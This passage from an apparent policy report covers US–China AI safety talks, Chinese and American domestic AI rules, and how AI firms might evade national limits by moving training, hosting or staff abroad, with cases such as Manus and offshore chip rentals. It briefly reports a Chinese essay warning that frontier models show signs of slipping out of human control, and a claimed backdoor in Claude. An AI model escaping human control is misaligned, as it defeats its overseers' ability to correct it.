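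It is unclear whether that session took place. In October, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when it would be held and whether senior officials would attend. According to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*, the spokeswoman, Mao Ning, suggested asking the department responsible but did not name it. On 17 November, EconoTimes still described the talks as due. Bessent had said that Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November would advance the dialogue, so officials may have met around then. But the official Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention a session or any result from one.

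Bessent did announce one result, on military AI, in a television interview the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing it in two ways: humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and no "major military operation" should begin without a human. A drone that chose its own target in a minor clash would break the first rule but probably not the second. Neither version defines "involved", so an officer who approves hundreds of targets an hour on a computer's recommendation could count as involved.

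The Chinese account of the same meeting, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), does not include the understanding. In this account, Xi called for the two countries to communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times, and Trump asked for more cooperation in several areas, including super intelligence. Summaries of this kind leave out a good deal, so the omission doesn't mean that China disputes Bessent's version, but China could easily deny or reinterpret the understanding later. The Lima statement covered less but had firmer support, because both governments put it in writing. More than a week after Shenzhen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

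### What Chinese officials have asked for

Xi has repeatedly called this year for AI to stay under human control. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July, he urged countries to "ensure that AI is always under human control" and called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Xiao reports that safety was one of the four main parts of the speech. Xi used almost the same words about human control at the White House in September, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026), and again in Shenzhen.

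The phrase commits China to less than it might appear to. A government can double the size of its training runs and still say that humans control the result. The phrase would require a halt only if Chinese leaders came to believe that nobody could control the next generation of models.

Some people in the Chinese system write as if humans could lose control of AI. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models were already showing signs of slipping out of human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, or runaway recursive self-improvement, might endanger humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative a Chinese outlet, according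 to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post. Evidence of what China's leaders believe about loss of control is scarce, and an essay in the Party's own journal is better evidence than an open letter from scientists. But it doesn't show what the leadership would give up to avoid the danger.

Chinese officials also have a settled preference for making any rules through the United Nations. In September a foreign reporter suggested to the foreign ministry that the new incident channel was closer to the American approach, a limited arrangement for warnings, than to the broad multilateral rules China had long supported. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, neither accepted nor rejected the comparison. He said that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI and that China was willing to keep talking to the United States, as Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026) reported. China has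 also launched its own international body in Shanghai, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

The most direct question came on 8 December, when a Bloomberg reporter asked whether China agreed with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei had said that he opposed a pause by American companies alone, but that everyone should act if a truly global and verifiable pause that included China could be arranged. According to the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Mao replied that China had noted the remarks. She spoke of improving measures against loss of control and getting the degree of regulation right, then said that China supported discussion at the UN and similar bodies, leading to a framework with broad agreement.

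China's answer was neither a yes nor a no. China may sincerely want other countries to take part, and it has some reason to distrust a limit designed by an American company. But a framework that needs broad agreement among UN members would take years, so the answer would also suit a government that wanted to delay the decision.

### What each government has done at home

China regulates its AI companies more heavily than the United States does. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, describes a system built up over four years in which developers must register and test their models, and experts from industry, universities and government write the technical standards. The early rules were meant to protect China's controls on information. Later ones cover labels on AI-generated content, companion chatbots and, increasingly, AI agents. Sheehan thinks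 none of this dramatically slowed innovation. On 3 November, China's economic planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for every stage of an AI system's life, according to the Chinese news site ifeng.

Trump's public position is much less favourable to rules. Before meeting Xi in September, he posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which The Business Times took as a sign that he still opposed guardrails. In Shenzhen, he rejected global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

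The Trump administration has nevertheless taken some steps. In June it issued an executive order and a memorandum on AI security, which Xiao reads as placing AI safety firmly within national security policy. On 29 September, four days after Xi's visit ended, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

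Chinese companies must obey their government's rules, whereas American companies can in principle withdraw from the Accord. But both sets of measures cover how a company tests, labels and manages its models, and neither limits how large its next model can be.

The Accord might still help a future agreement. The United States could not promise China that American laboratories were keeping to a limit unless outsiders could inspect them. Independent auditors with proper access would be a start, but nobody yet knows how much access they will get. Chinese officials would also have little reason to trust auditors hired by American companies.

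### Whether talks lead to restraint

People who see the talks as a start tend to hope for small steps first. Xiao would begin with misuse by terrorists and criminals, where the two governments' interests are closest. A joint technical group would meet regularly to compare testing methods and incident reports, and agencies would name emergency contacts, which could grow into a proper crisis system as confidence increased. Xiao's stated aim is to manage shared risks and avoid crises, and the proposals do not include a limit on frontier development.

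The Cold War offers some support for starting small, but it also shows how slow progress can be. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, but did not agree to cap their long-range missiles until 1972, and they kept building them in the meantime. If frontier training compute kept doubling every six months, as it has recently, it would grow more than 250,000-fold in nine years. The trend may well slow down before then, but AI would still be very different by the time an agreement that slow was reached.

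Sheehan instead expects what he calls "AI safety in parallel". He thinks binding, enforceable agreements are probably impossible for now, and that the most important decisions will be made within each country. Each government will reduce the risks because its own security requires it, whatever the other does. Talks can still help both do this better, because American researchers have more experience of testing models for dangerous abilities, such as evading human control, and Chinese officials have more experience of running a regulatory system.

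Some of this knowledge is risky to share, because a method of testing for a dangerous ability can be close to a method of building it. Sheehan's rule is to weigh how much safety a technique adds against how much capability it adds. If it made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, the United States should probably want even an adversary to have it.

The other benefit Sheehan sees is mutual awareness. Without any information, each side will assume that its rival is ignoring safety to win. He doesn't expect American officials to believe Chinese assurances, but he thinks a long technical conversation reveals whether the other side has thought hard about a risk, which is useful evidence about what it might do. This could matter a lot in a stag hunt, where each state's choice depends on what it expects of the other. A dialogue could raise each side's confidence that the other fears the same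 disaster, though it could not reveal a secret training run.

Sheehan's account fits the record best of those available. Neither the Accord nor China's legislative plan depends on what the other country does, and Bessent's agenda for November closely resembled Sheehan's proposals from July. But the account fits partly because it requires so little. Like MacCarthy and Schonander's proposal, it could not produce a slowdown that required sacrifice, and Sheehan accepts that his approach might not be enough.

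One of Sheehan's conditions already looks hard to meet. He insists that the dialogue must not involve bargaining, with China offering more safety in return for looser chip controls, because a government that adopted safety measures as a concession would do so half-heartedly. Yet the first exchange took place within trade talks, whose purpose is bargaining. Xiao asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a round of talks. The United States tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen summit.

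That timing supports a more sceptical view, in which the talks change little while the rivalry gets worse. Xiao favours the talks but gives plenty of evidence for this view. After the release of Kimi K3 in July, American politicians accused Chinese firms of copying abilities from American models, and Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. China's commerce ministry accused the United States of double standards and hegemony. Washington restricted imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots on security grounds. A Chinese government database reported what it called a backdoor in Claude, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude. In the interview where he announced the military understanding, Bessent called for American laboratories to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

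Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe. But she said they find it very hard to act forcefully together because both have declared AI essential to global competition. Her comments came in a month when Anthropic and OpenAI had each announced that they were slowing down.

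The sceptics have a harder time explaining why the talks survived. The two governments created the channel in September despite the accusations of July and August, and their leaders met in November despite the new chip controls. Bessent argues that human control of military force has nothing to do with competition, and the two sides do seem able to keep that narrow subject separate from their other disputes. The talks may also have survived because neither government had to give up much. None of the commitments made since Lima would slow either one down, so a government that hoped for a mutual limit and a government that intended to win a race could both have accepted all of them. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami, where the main business left over from Shenzhen is tariffs.

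## How can an AI firm escape a national rule by moving?

If the United States or China limited frontier development, its AI firms could move some of their work abroad. Whether that freed them from the limit would depend on what they moved and what the limit covered.

A government can apply a rule, such as a cap on training runs, to every run on its soil, every run by one of its own companies, every model sold to its residents, or every run on chips from its own suppliers. Renting a data centre abroad would let a firm escape only the first of these caps.

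### What a firm can move

| What moves | A rule the firm can escape | A rule that would still apply |
|---|---|---|
| Legal seat | Duties on companies incorporated in the country | Limits on training or selling there |
| Training runs | A cap on training inside the country | A cap on its own companies wherever they train |
| Model hosting | Rules on servers and stored data in the country | Rules on serving its residents |
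| Research staff | Rules on work done in the country | Conditions on the chips the staff use |
| Markets served | Safety conditions on products sold there | A cap on training inside the country |

A firm can change its legal home with little more than paperwork. Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice* notes that since 2022 companies have needed the consent of only a majority of shareholders, not all of them, to leave Delaware, the usual legal home of American firms. Tesla and SpaceX have since moved their legal homes to Texas. But if a firm reincorporates elsewhere without moving its engineers and machines, it must still obey the local rules on what they do. It also needs managers, shareholders and access to large markets, all of which give governments some hold over it.

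A firm can go further by moving its training runs abroad. *AI regulation*, by Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, describes a precedent from copyright law. Google scanned the books for Google Books in the United States, where it could rely on the fair-use defence. It avoided liability under European copyright law because the copying happened outside Europe, even though Europeans could use the service. An AI developer might try something similar. The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but it is an open question whether that law covers training outside the EU.

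Moving a training run within one country can be trivial. Josephson noted in *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that Google listed no data centres in California but had two in Nevada and one in Oregon. Moving a frontier training run to another country is harder, because few countries other than the United States and China have enough chips.

A firm can host a finished model abroad, which takes fewer machines than training it, and serve customers over the internet. Moving the hosting works badly against a rule about the customers themselves. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) recount in *Red Teaming AI Policy* that Google tried to escape an Illinois law on biometric data by arguing that the relevant conduct took place on remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the case because Illinois residents had taken the photographs involved and uploaded them from Illinois.

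A firm could also keep its AI abroad and send only something made from its output across the border. In one of Yew and colleagues' examples, AI models outside the EU label the speech, sound and pictures in a video. A simple rule-based program, also outside the EU, merges the labels into a single tag, which European users then use to search. The firm could then argue that nobody in Europe was using the AI's output. Yew and colleagues call this "avoision", which means obeying the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. The AI Act was new, so they had few real cases and took most of their evidence from other industries. The Act's drafters anticipated the tactic, and its preamble extends the law to foreign systems whose output is "intended to be used in the Union".

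Staff probably take the longest to move, but their location can affect which laws apply to a firm. The AI Act applies to organisations that use AI systems within the EU, wherever the developer is. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, suggests that an American firm could come under the Act if technical staff in a European office used its internal coding agent. The firm could avoid this by moving those jobs outside the EU. Inference Magazine expects such moves to become easier as AI agents do more of the work, because agents, unlike people, can switch between data centres. If automated AI research advanced far enough, a firm could move most of its research by renting chips in another country.

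A firm that leaves a market avoids the conditions on selling there but loses the revenue. It is still subject to any limit on training in its home country.

A rule attached to chips is the hardest to escape by moving, because a firm needs chips wherever it trains and TSMC makes almost all the leading ones. The supplier's government can also apply its conditions to foreign buyers. But the rule weakens if existing suppliers lose market share. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), which compares the actors a law can target, from chip manufacturers to end users, warns that measures that decentralise the industry may make enforcement harder. If strict conditions drove buyers to new chipmakers in other countries, governments would have more suppliers to control, and each government would have authority over a smaller share of them.

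### The regulatory game

Lancieri and colleagues describe regulation as a game between governments and companies. A government first decides whether to regulate a new technology. If it does, it usually starts with conduct inside its own borders, where it has police and regulators and a local rule is often enough.

Each company then complies, evades the rule or leaves the market. Evading the rule here means moving an activity to a country with lighter rules while still hoping to supply customers in the country the company left. Evasion is expensive for a business that depends on large physical assets or bulky goods, since a government can seize a factory or stop cars at a port. It is much cheaper for a digital service such as online gambling.

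If companies evade the rule, the government can tolerate the evasion, enforce the rule harder or extend the rule to conduct abroad. American and European antitrust authorities extended their rules to cover international cartels, and can now prosecute an agreement that raises prices at home even if the companies made it overseas. The US Congress also extended its rules abroad after a court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails stored in Europe. The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American companies to hand over data in response to a warrant, wherever they store it.

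The game can end with no rule, with general compliance, with some companies complying while others evade the rule successfully, or with companies leaving the market. Lancieri and colleagues think evasion is fairly rare, even among digital firms, partly because companies know that governments can extend their rules. This is an informed impression, since they don't count cases.

Frontier AI doesn't fit the model neatly, because a finished AI model is as easy to send abroad as any other file, but a frontier training run depends on a huge data centre. Lancieri and colleagues expected data to replace computing power as the main bottleneck in AI, which would make training easier to relocate. If large data centres remain scarce, moving a frontier training run will stay much harder than moving a book scanner.

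A company that moves can influence the rules in other countries. If moving saves it money, it can share some of the gain with its new host through jobs and exports, which gives the host a reason to keep its rules light while other countries bear the harm. Lancieri and colleagues cite Ireland, which attracted technology firms with low taxes and light regulation and prompted Luxembourg and the Netherlands to match its incentives.

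Large countries can also host firms that move to escape national rules. In a later summary of their work, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold interpret Donald Trump's executive order of January 2025, which rescinded several of Joe Biden's AI safety measures, as a possible invitation for companies to move operations to the United States. Other countries would find it far harder to pressure the United States than a smaller host such as Ireland.

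Governments that lose firms this way can extend their rules abroad. If several do so, a company may face conflicting duties and have to make different products for different countries, which raises its costs. Lancieri and colleagues derive four possible results.

| Global outcome | When it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Many local regimes | Governments tolerate some evasion, and adapting products is cheap | Consumer protection |
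| Harmonisation | Governments decide that conflicting rules cost too much | Antitrust policy |
| One market's rules spread | Companies prefer a single product, and other governments don't object | USB-C sockets on iPhones |
| Fragmentation | Governments insist on their own rules whatever the cost | Content moderation |

For AI, they predict fragmented rules, with occasional cooperation among countries with similar interests, because governments consider leadership in AI too important to accept someone else's rules. They think broad harmonisation would require something like a growing international consensus that AI threatens humanity and needs safeguards similar to those for nuclear weapons. Advocates of joint restraint are trying to create that consensus, so the prediction depends partly on whether they succeed.

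### When moving pays

The threat of a wider rule can keep a firm at home. Suppose, for illustration, that escaping a rule is worth $6 billion to a firm, and that moving costs $2 billion whether or not the firm escapes. If the government blocks the escape, the firm gains nothing and loses a further $10 billion in fines and disruption.

If p is the chance of being blocked, the firm's average gain in billions of dollars is 6(1 − p) − 2 − 10p, or 4 − 16p. This is positive only if p is below 25%. A government could therefore deter the firm even if it would probably fail to stop it, as long as its chance of success was above 25%.

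The threshold depends on how much has to move. If the firm could escape by renting foreign servers for $0.5 billion, it would accept a risk of up to about 34%. If it also had to relocate its researchers, at a total cost of $4 billion, the threshold would fall to 12.5%. Heavier penalties also lower the threshold. With the original moving cost, a loss of $20 billion instead of $10 billion would reduce it to about 15%.

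The firm saves nothing by moving if the rule applies to every model sold in the country, wherever it was trained. It would spend $2 billion on the move and still have to comply in order to sell there. It could avoid the rule by giving up that market, but that makes sense only if the market is worth less to it than the $6 billion cost of complying. A large country therefore has a good chance of getting the firm to comply, while a small one may lose the product.

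### How a large market's rules spread

A firm that complies with a large market's rules sometimes applies them everywhere else. Anu Bradford, a legal scholar, calls this the Brussels Effect when the rules come from the EU. David Vogel coined the older term, the California Effect, in 1995, partly because other American states had followed California's strict limits on car emissions. The effect is de facto when companies change their products elsewhere by choice, and de jure when other governments copy the law.

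Josephson sets out Bradford's five conditions and applies them to AI rules in California:

1. The market is large compared with the alternatives, so leaving it is costly.
2. The government has the expertise and resources to enforce the rule.
3. It has the political will to set a strict standard.
4. The target is inelastic, which means that a firm can't escape the rule by moving whatever the rule covers. Ships fail this test, because owners can register them in countries with lax rules.
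5. The product is non-divisible, which means that making a separate version for the strict market costs more than selling the compliant version everywhere. Google, for instance, could not easily tell which users were European, so it changed its data practices worldwide.

In 2022, Josephson estimated about an 80% chance of a California Effect if California set safety requirements for any model trained on Californians' personal data. Large training sets come from all over the internet, and a developer can't reliably find and remove Californians' data, even if it trains the model in London. He gave the same odds for risk-based rules like those the EU was then drafting, but only about 20% for safety requirements triggered by the amount of training compute. These estimates are one person's judgement.

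Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, also expected parts of the AI Act to spread. Their forecast was strongest for some products that the draft law called high-risk, such as medical devices. They estimated that high-risk products made up 5–15% of the EU's AI market. A developer may have to build safeguards into such a product early, so selling a version without them would mean maintaining two separate versions. Siegmann and Anderljung call this "early forking" and expected many firms to avoid the expense by selling the European version elsewhere too.

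Lancieri and colleagues, writing later, doubt that the EU's AI rules will spread like this. They point out that Apple and Meta had held back AI models from Europe because of its regulations, and they think other governments have too much at stake to let the EU set the rules. The forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because a maker of medical software has little reason to fight a safety standard, even one that a government might resist for frontier models.

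The EU also delayed the test when *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the AI Act in July 2026. The changes include later dates for the high-risk rules and new enforcement powers for the EU's AI Office, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial guide.

### Why rules on sale travel better than rules on training

A firm can avoid a rule on local training by training in another country, but moving won't free it from a rule on sales if it still wants that country's customers. Bradford, quoted by Josephson, makes a similar point about human rights: the EU can easily keep a substandard product off its market, but it has little power over the conduct of people who never enter it.

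For this reason, Josephson expects a rule on models built in California to be easy to evade. A rule that barred large models without certain safeguards from California would apply wherever they were trained. Josephson's low odds for compute rules therefore have little to do with firms moving away. One reason for those low odds was that he found almost no public demand for such rules in 2022. That has changed somewhat, since California passed SB 53, a law on large frontier developers, in 2025.

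His other reason is more worrying for anyone who wants to limit training. Developers save copies of a model during training. If California set conditions for models above a certain amount of training compute, a firm could sell Californians a copy saved before training passed that threshold and sell the finished model elsewhere. The firm would spend little extra, because both versions would come from the same run. The version sold in California would comply with the rule, but the large training run would still have taken place.

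A rule on sale, like a limit on release, does not cover a model that the firm keeps in-house. Pistillo reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and cites an estimate by the research group METR that the best in-house models were about two months ahead of the public ones in early 2026. A firm could use an in-house model for automated AI research and never sell it, so a rule on sale would miss some of the work that advocates of restraint most want to limit.

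It is unsettled whether the AI Act covers in-house models. Pistillo, writing before the July amendment, finds several ways it might. The Act covers developers that put an AI system into service, which includes supplying it for their "own use in the Union". It also covers foreign systems whose output is used there. General-purpose models fall within the Act when a firm places them on the market, but under the preamble, a model counts as on the market once its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service.

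Some in-house use may fall outside the Act. The Act exempts systems and models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research and development. Its preamble also excludes a firm's own model if the firm uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo concludes that the Act could cover in-house use unless the research exemption applies, so AI that does AI research is one of the hardest cases. Even on a broad interpretation, the firm needs some connection to Europe. A firm that trained and used a model only in Nevada, and sent none of the output to European staff or customers, would probably be outside the Act.

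In-house models also change the relocation example. If the rule follows products to market, but half of the $6 billion gain comes from models the firm would never sell, moving the training abroad would save $3 billion instead of nothing. The move would be profitable if the chance of being blocked was below about 8%. That threshold is much lower than 25%, but a firm that expected its government to do nothing would still move.

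California's law does address in-house use, by requiring large frontier developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are confidential, and legislators had cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill. A frontier developer could easily pay that fine. Californian officials may learn from the summaries about a dangerous model that nobody outside the firm has used, but the law does not limit how large the next model can be, and a foreign government would have no right to see the summaries.

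A government that wants to limit in-house models therefore has to regulate training, and a rule that covers only local data centres leaves firms free to train abroad. A rule attached to a firm's owners or its chips would be harder to escape, but only governments with authority over those owners or chip suppliers can impose one. For frontier AI, those are mostly the United States and China. The EU's large market gives it influence over which models firms sell, but much less over what an American or Chinese laboratory trains for its own use.

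## Have AI firms moved, and what has stopped them?

AI firms have threatened to leave places with strict rules, kept products out of them, and rented chips abroad. One startup, Manus, moved its whole business from China to Singapore. But there is no public evidence that a frontier developer has moved its headquarters or its main training work to another country to escape a limit on AI development.

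| Type of evidence | Case | What happened | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | OpenAI and the EU, 2023 | Its chief executive said it might stop operating there, then said it had no plans to | Weak as a sign of intent |
| Threat | OpenAI and California, 2025 | Executives reportedly discussed leaving, but the company stayed | Weak |
| Withheld products | Apple and Meta in the EU, 2024 | Both kept some AI products out of Europe | Strong, but neither firm moved |
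| Partial move | Chinese developers | They rented American chips in data centres outside China | Strong |
| Completed move | Manus, 2025 | It moved to Singapore and sold itself to Meta, and Beijing reversed the sale | Strong, but Manus did not build frontier models |

### Threats, and products kept out of Europe

In May 2023, while the EU was drafting its AI Act, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman told reporters in London that the company would try to comply but would stop operating in Europe if it couldn't. Two days later he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave, and in September it announced a new office in Dublin. Altman was talking about leaving a market, which would not have affected where OpenAI trained its models.

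OpenAI's reported talk of leaving California came closer to a real relocation, though the evidence for it is thinner. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI executives had discussed moving out of the state because of political resistance to the company's plan to restructure as a more conventional business. OpenAI said it had no plans to leave. The next month California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, let the restructuring go ahead and announced that OpenAI had promised to stay. He wanted that promise, which suggests that the possibility of a move mattered in the negotiations. But the dispute was about a charity's assets, and a firm that moved to Texas would still have to obey any federal limit on training.

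Firms have been more willing to act when they only had to hold back a product. In June 2024, Apple said it would delay its Apple Intelligence features in the EU, and blamed a European competition law, the Digital Markets Act. The features reached European iPhones the following spring. In July 2024, Meta said it would keep its next models that handle both images and text out of the EU because regulation there was too unpredictable. It still trained them and released them elsewhere.

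### Manus leaves China

Manus is the fullest documented case of an AI firm changing countries. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, started in Beijing and became famous in early 2025 for an AI agent that could carry out complex tasks with little supervision. The agent ran on Western language models, according to The Standard's *China orders Meta to unwind US2 billion buy of AI startup Manus*, a Reuters report. That spring Benchmark, an American venture capital firm, led a $75 million investment that valued the company at $500 million, according to Caixin Global (2026).

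In July 2025, Manus closed its offices in China, laid off dozens of employees and moved to Singapore. People familiar with the move told Reuters that the company had not asked Chinese regulators for approval. Reincorporating in Singapore let it get around American limits on investment in Chinese AI firms and Chinese limits on sending intellectual property and capital abroad. Gordon (2026) adds in a Fortune report, *China’s decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal*, that a Singaporean company might have found it easier to get Nvidia chips. The US Treasury had reportedly been looking into Benchmark's investment in Manus.

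Meta bought the startup Manus in December 2025 for about $2 billion and said Manus would end its remaining operations in China. China's commerce ministry announced an investigation within days. In March 2026, regulators summoned two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing for talks and then barred them from leaving the country. On 27 April, China's economic planning agency prohibited the foreign investment in Manus and ordered the parties to withdraw from the deal.

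By then the deal was hard to reverse. Manus employees were working in Meta's Singapore offices, and earlier investors, including the Chinese technology company Tencent, had received their money. Beijing still gave the companies several weeks to undo the sale and restore Manus's Chinese assets to their original state, according to The Next Web's *Meta prepares to unwind its $2 billion Manus acquisition after China’s block*, which cited the Wall Street Journal.

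Meta complied and shut Manus staff out of its internal data systems from the beginning of June, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). Tencent and other early investors planned to buy the company back for $2 billion, and Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026).

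On 11 August, Manus announced that it would become independent again and would delete some data going back to late December. It said it had to do this to meet regulatory requirements "in specific parts of the world", according to Alliance News' *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026). By early September the founding team was back in charge, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026). It was still unclear who would own the company, though Tencent might become the largest shareholder, according to China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026).

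Beijing reversed the sale, but news reports in August and September still described Manus as based in Singapore. China had power over the company partly because the founders were in the country and partly because the technology originated there. Jason Jia of the law firm Zhong Lun told Caixin Global that some of Manus's tools, such as software that learns users' preferences, fell under Chinese export restrictions. He thought the move to Singapore and the transfer of data across the border had triggered the rules, though a violation would be difficult to prove.

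Gordon suggests that Chinese officials may have cared less about Manus's technology than about other startups copying its move, which people in the industry call "Singapore washing". Gordon also compares Manus with TikTok and Shein, two Chinese-founded companies that set up in Singapore but did not escape political trouble. Ben Chester Cheong of the Singapore University of Social Sciences told Reuters that Chinese firms would keep moving there, but might need to show that their management, research, data and intellectual property had really moved too.

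Gordon points out that future founders could avoid the problem by starting abroad. A government has much less power over a company that was never based in the country. It is too late for an established laboratory such as Moonshot to do this, and Beijing was also increasing its control over laboratories in China. Bloomberg reported in April that Chinese officials were considering requiring AI companies to get approval before taking American investment, and that Moonshot and ByteDance had received warnings.

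The Manus case shows that a government can punish a relocation months after it happens. It is weaker evidence about frontier developers, because Manus needed no huge data centre and could move by closing some offices. Manus also moved to get American money and probably American chips, rather than to escape a safety rule.

### Chinese developers rent chips abroad

Chinese developers have found it easier to move their computing abroad than to move their companies. They keep their headquarters and researchers in China and rent American chips in other countries, often in Southeast Asia. This gets them around American export controls rather than any Chinese rule.

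Until November 2026, those controls had a large gap. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs them, decided in 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. Data centres could therefore sell remote access to customers in countries that could not receive the chips, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The law firm Greenberg Traurig says that since 2023, suppliers had needed a licence to ship advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. Those companies could still rent the same chips from somebody else.

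The best-known supplier is Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that provides Chinese firms with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. American authorities also suspect it of diverting chips into China (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). Singapore has investigated whether servers that exporters declared as bound for Malaysia later went elsewhere, and Malaysia has opened its own inquiry. Renting a chip in Malaysia and smuggling one into China are legally very different, but both depend on the authorities not knowing who ultimately uses the chip.

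The new rule took effect on 19 November. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies from China or any other country under an American arms embargo. These companies include foreign subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is in one of those countries. According to Tang, overseas data centres that serve such customers must identify their end users.

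According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. About 760 H100s would reach that threshold. Running for 90 days at 40% of full speed, they would perform about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, less than 1% of the 100,000-chip training run described earlier. A Chinese developer that stayed under the threshold at every site would need about 130 sites to match that run. It probably couldn't link them without exceeding the threshold, because the rule counts data centres together if they are networked to work as a single system.

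The rule also applies if an owner changes how it uses chips after export, so a data centre can't buy them for local customers and later rent them to a Chinese laboratory. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is a qualifying company headquartered in America.

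It is too early to measure the effect on Chinese AI. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases, and that this gap is expected to grow to a year or more if the company loses all its overseas computing. The same sources said that Z.ai could delay its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, until early 2027 or later. But GLM-5.5 was already behind schedule, partly because American firms had become better at stopping distillation, in which developers train a model on a stronger model's answers.

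Even so, the forecast is evidence that offshore training is happening, since Moonshot would have little reason to expect such a delay unless it relied heavily on foreign data centres. The forecast also suggests that Washington can slow a Chinese laboratory through its chip suppliers. An American government could use the same method to enforce a cap on training, although this rule is meant to preserve an advantage over China and doesn't limit American developers.

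Governments don't always use the power they have. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and two years later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still complaining that the department had been late to restrict chip exports to the company. According to Tang, Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China.

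### Could an American frontier firm leave?

In *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an essay for the AI safety research group Redwood Research, Woodruff argues that the American president could easily stop a frontier developer from leaving, and probably would. Woodruff says a company that wanted to escape the government's influence completely would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property, because the government could still cut it off if it kept renting from an American cloud provider.

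The president could start by using export controls to keep the company's chips in the country. The executive branch decides which goods need an export licence, and taking a controlled chip abroad counts as an export even if the owner doesn't sell it. The company could hardly move its chips in secret, because a frontier developer would need to move millions of them from data centres that the government already watches, whereas smugglers often move a few thousand at a time.

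A second law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, allows the president to freeze property and block transactions involving foreigners in response to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. A company leaving the country would almost certainly need a deal with a foreign landlord, bank or government, so the president could intervene even if the company left its chips behind. Neither power requires a vote in Congress, and violators can go to prison.

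The company could instead abandon what it had and start again. Woodruff thinks it would then lose its place at the frontier unless it was already extremely far ahead. It would need new chips, and Washington could threaten to deny American equipment and software to any manufacturer that supplied them. It would also lose its American investors, its American bank accounts and any foreign bank that wanted to keep doing business in the United States. One reader of the essay thought the loss of investors alone settled the question, citing figures of $340 billion in American venture capital investment in 2025, about 60% of the world total, and $58 billion in Europe.

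Other readers were less convinced. One asked how the argument fitted with a government that was letting Nvidia sell chips to China and allowing huge data centres in the Middle East. Woodruff accepted this as weak evidence that the administration might be more permissive than the essay assumed, but replied that chip sales bring profits and jobs to the United States and that the government can stop them later. A company that has left takes its profits with it and is hard to bring back.

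Another reader doubted that taking model files abroad would be illegal, since export controls did not seem to cover them. The reader was largely right. The Biden administration created a specific control on some model files in January 2025, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the wider rule containing it. The November 2026 rule formally removed the control. A president could still bring it back or use emergency powers, but for now the standing rules restrict chips much more tightly than the models trained on them.

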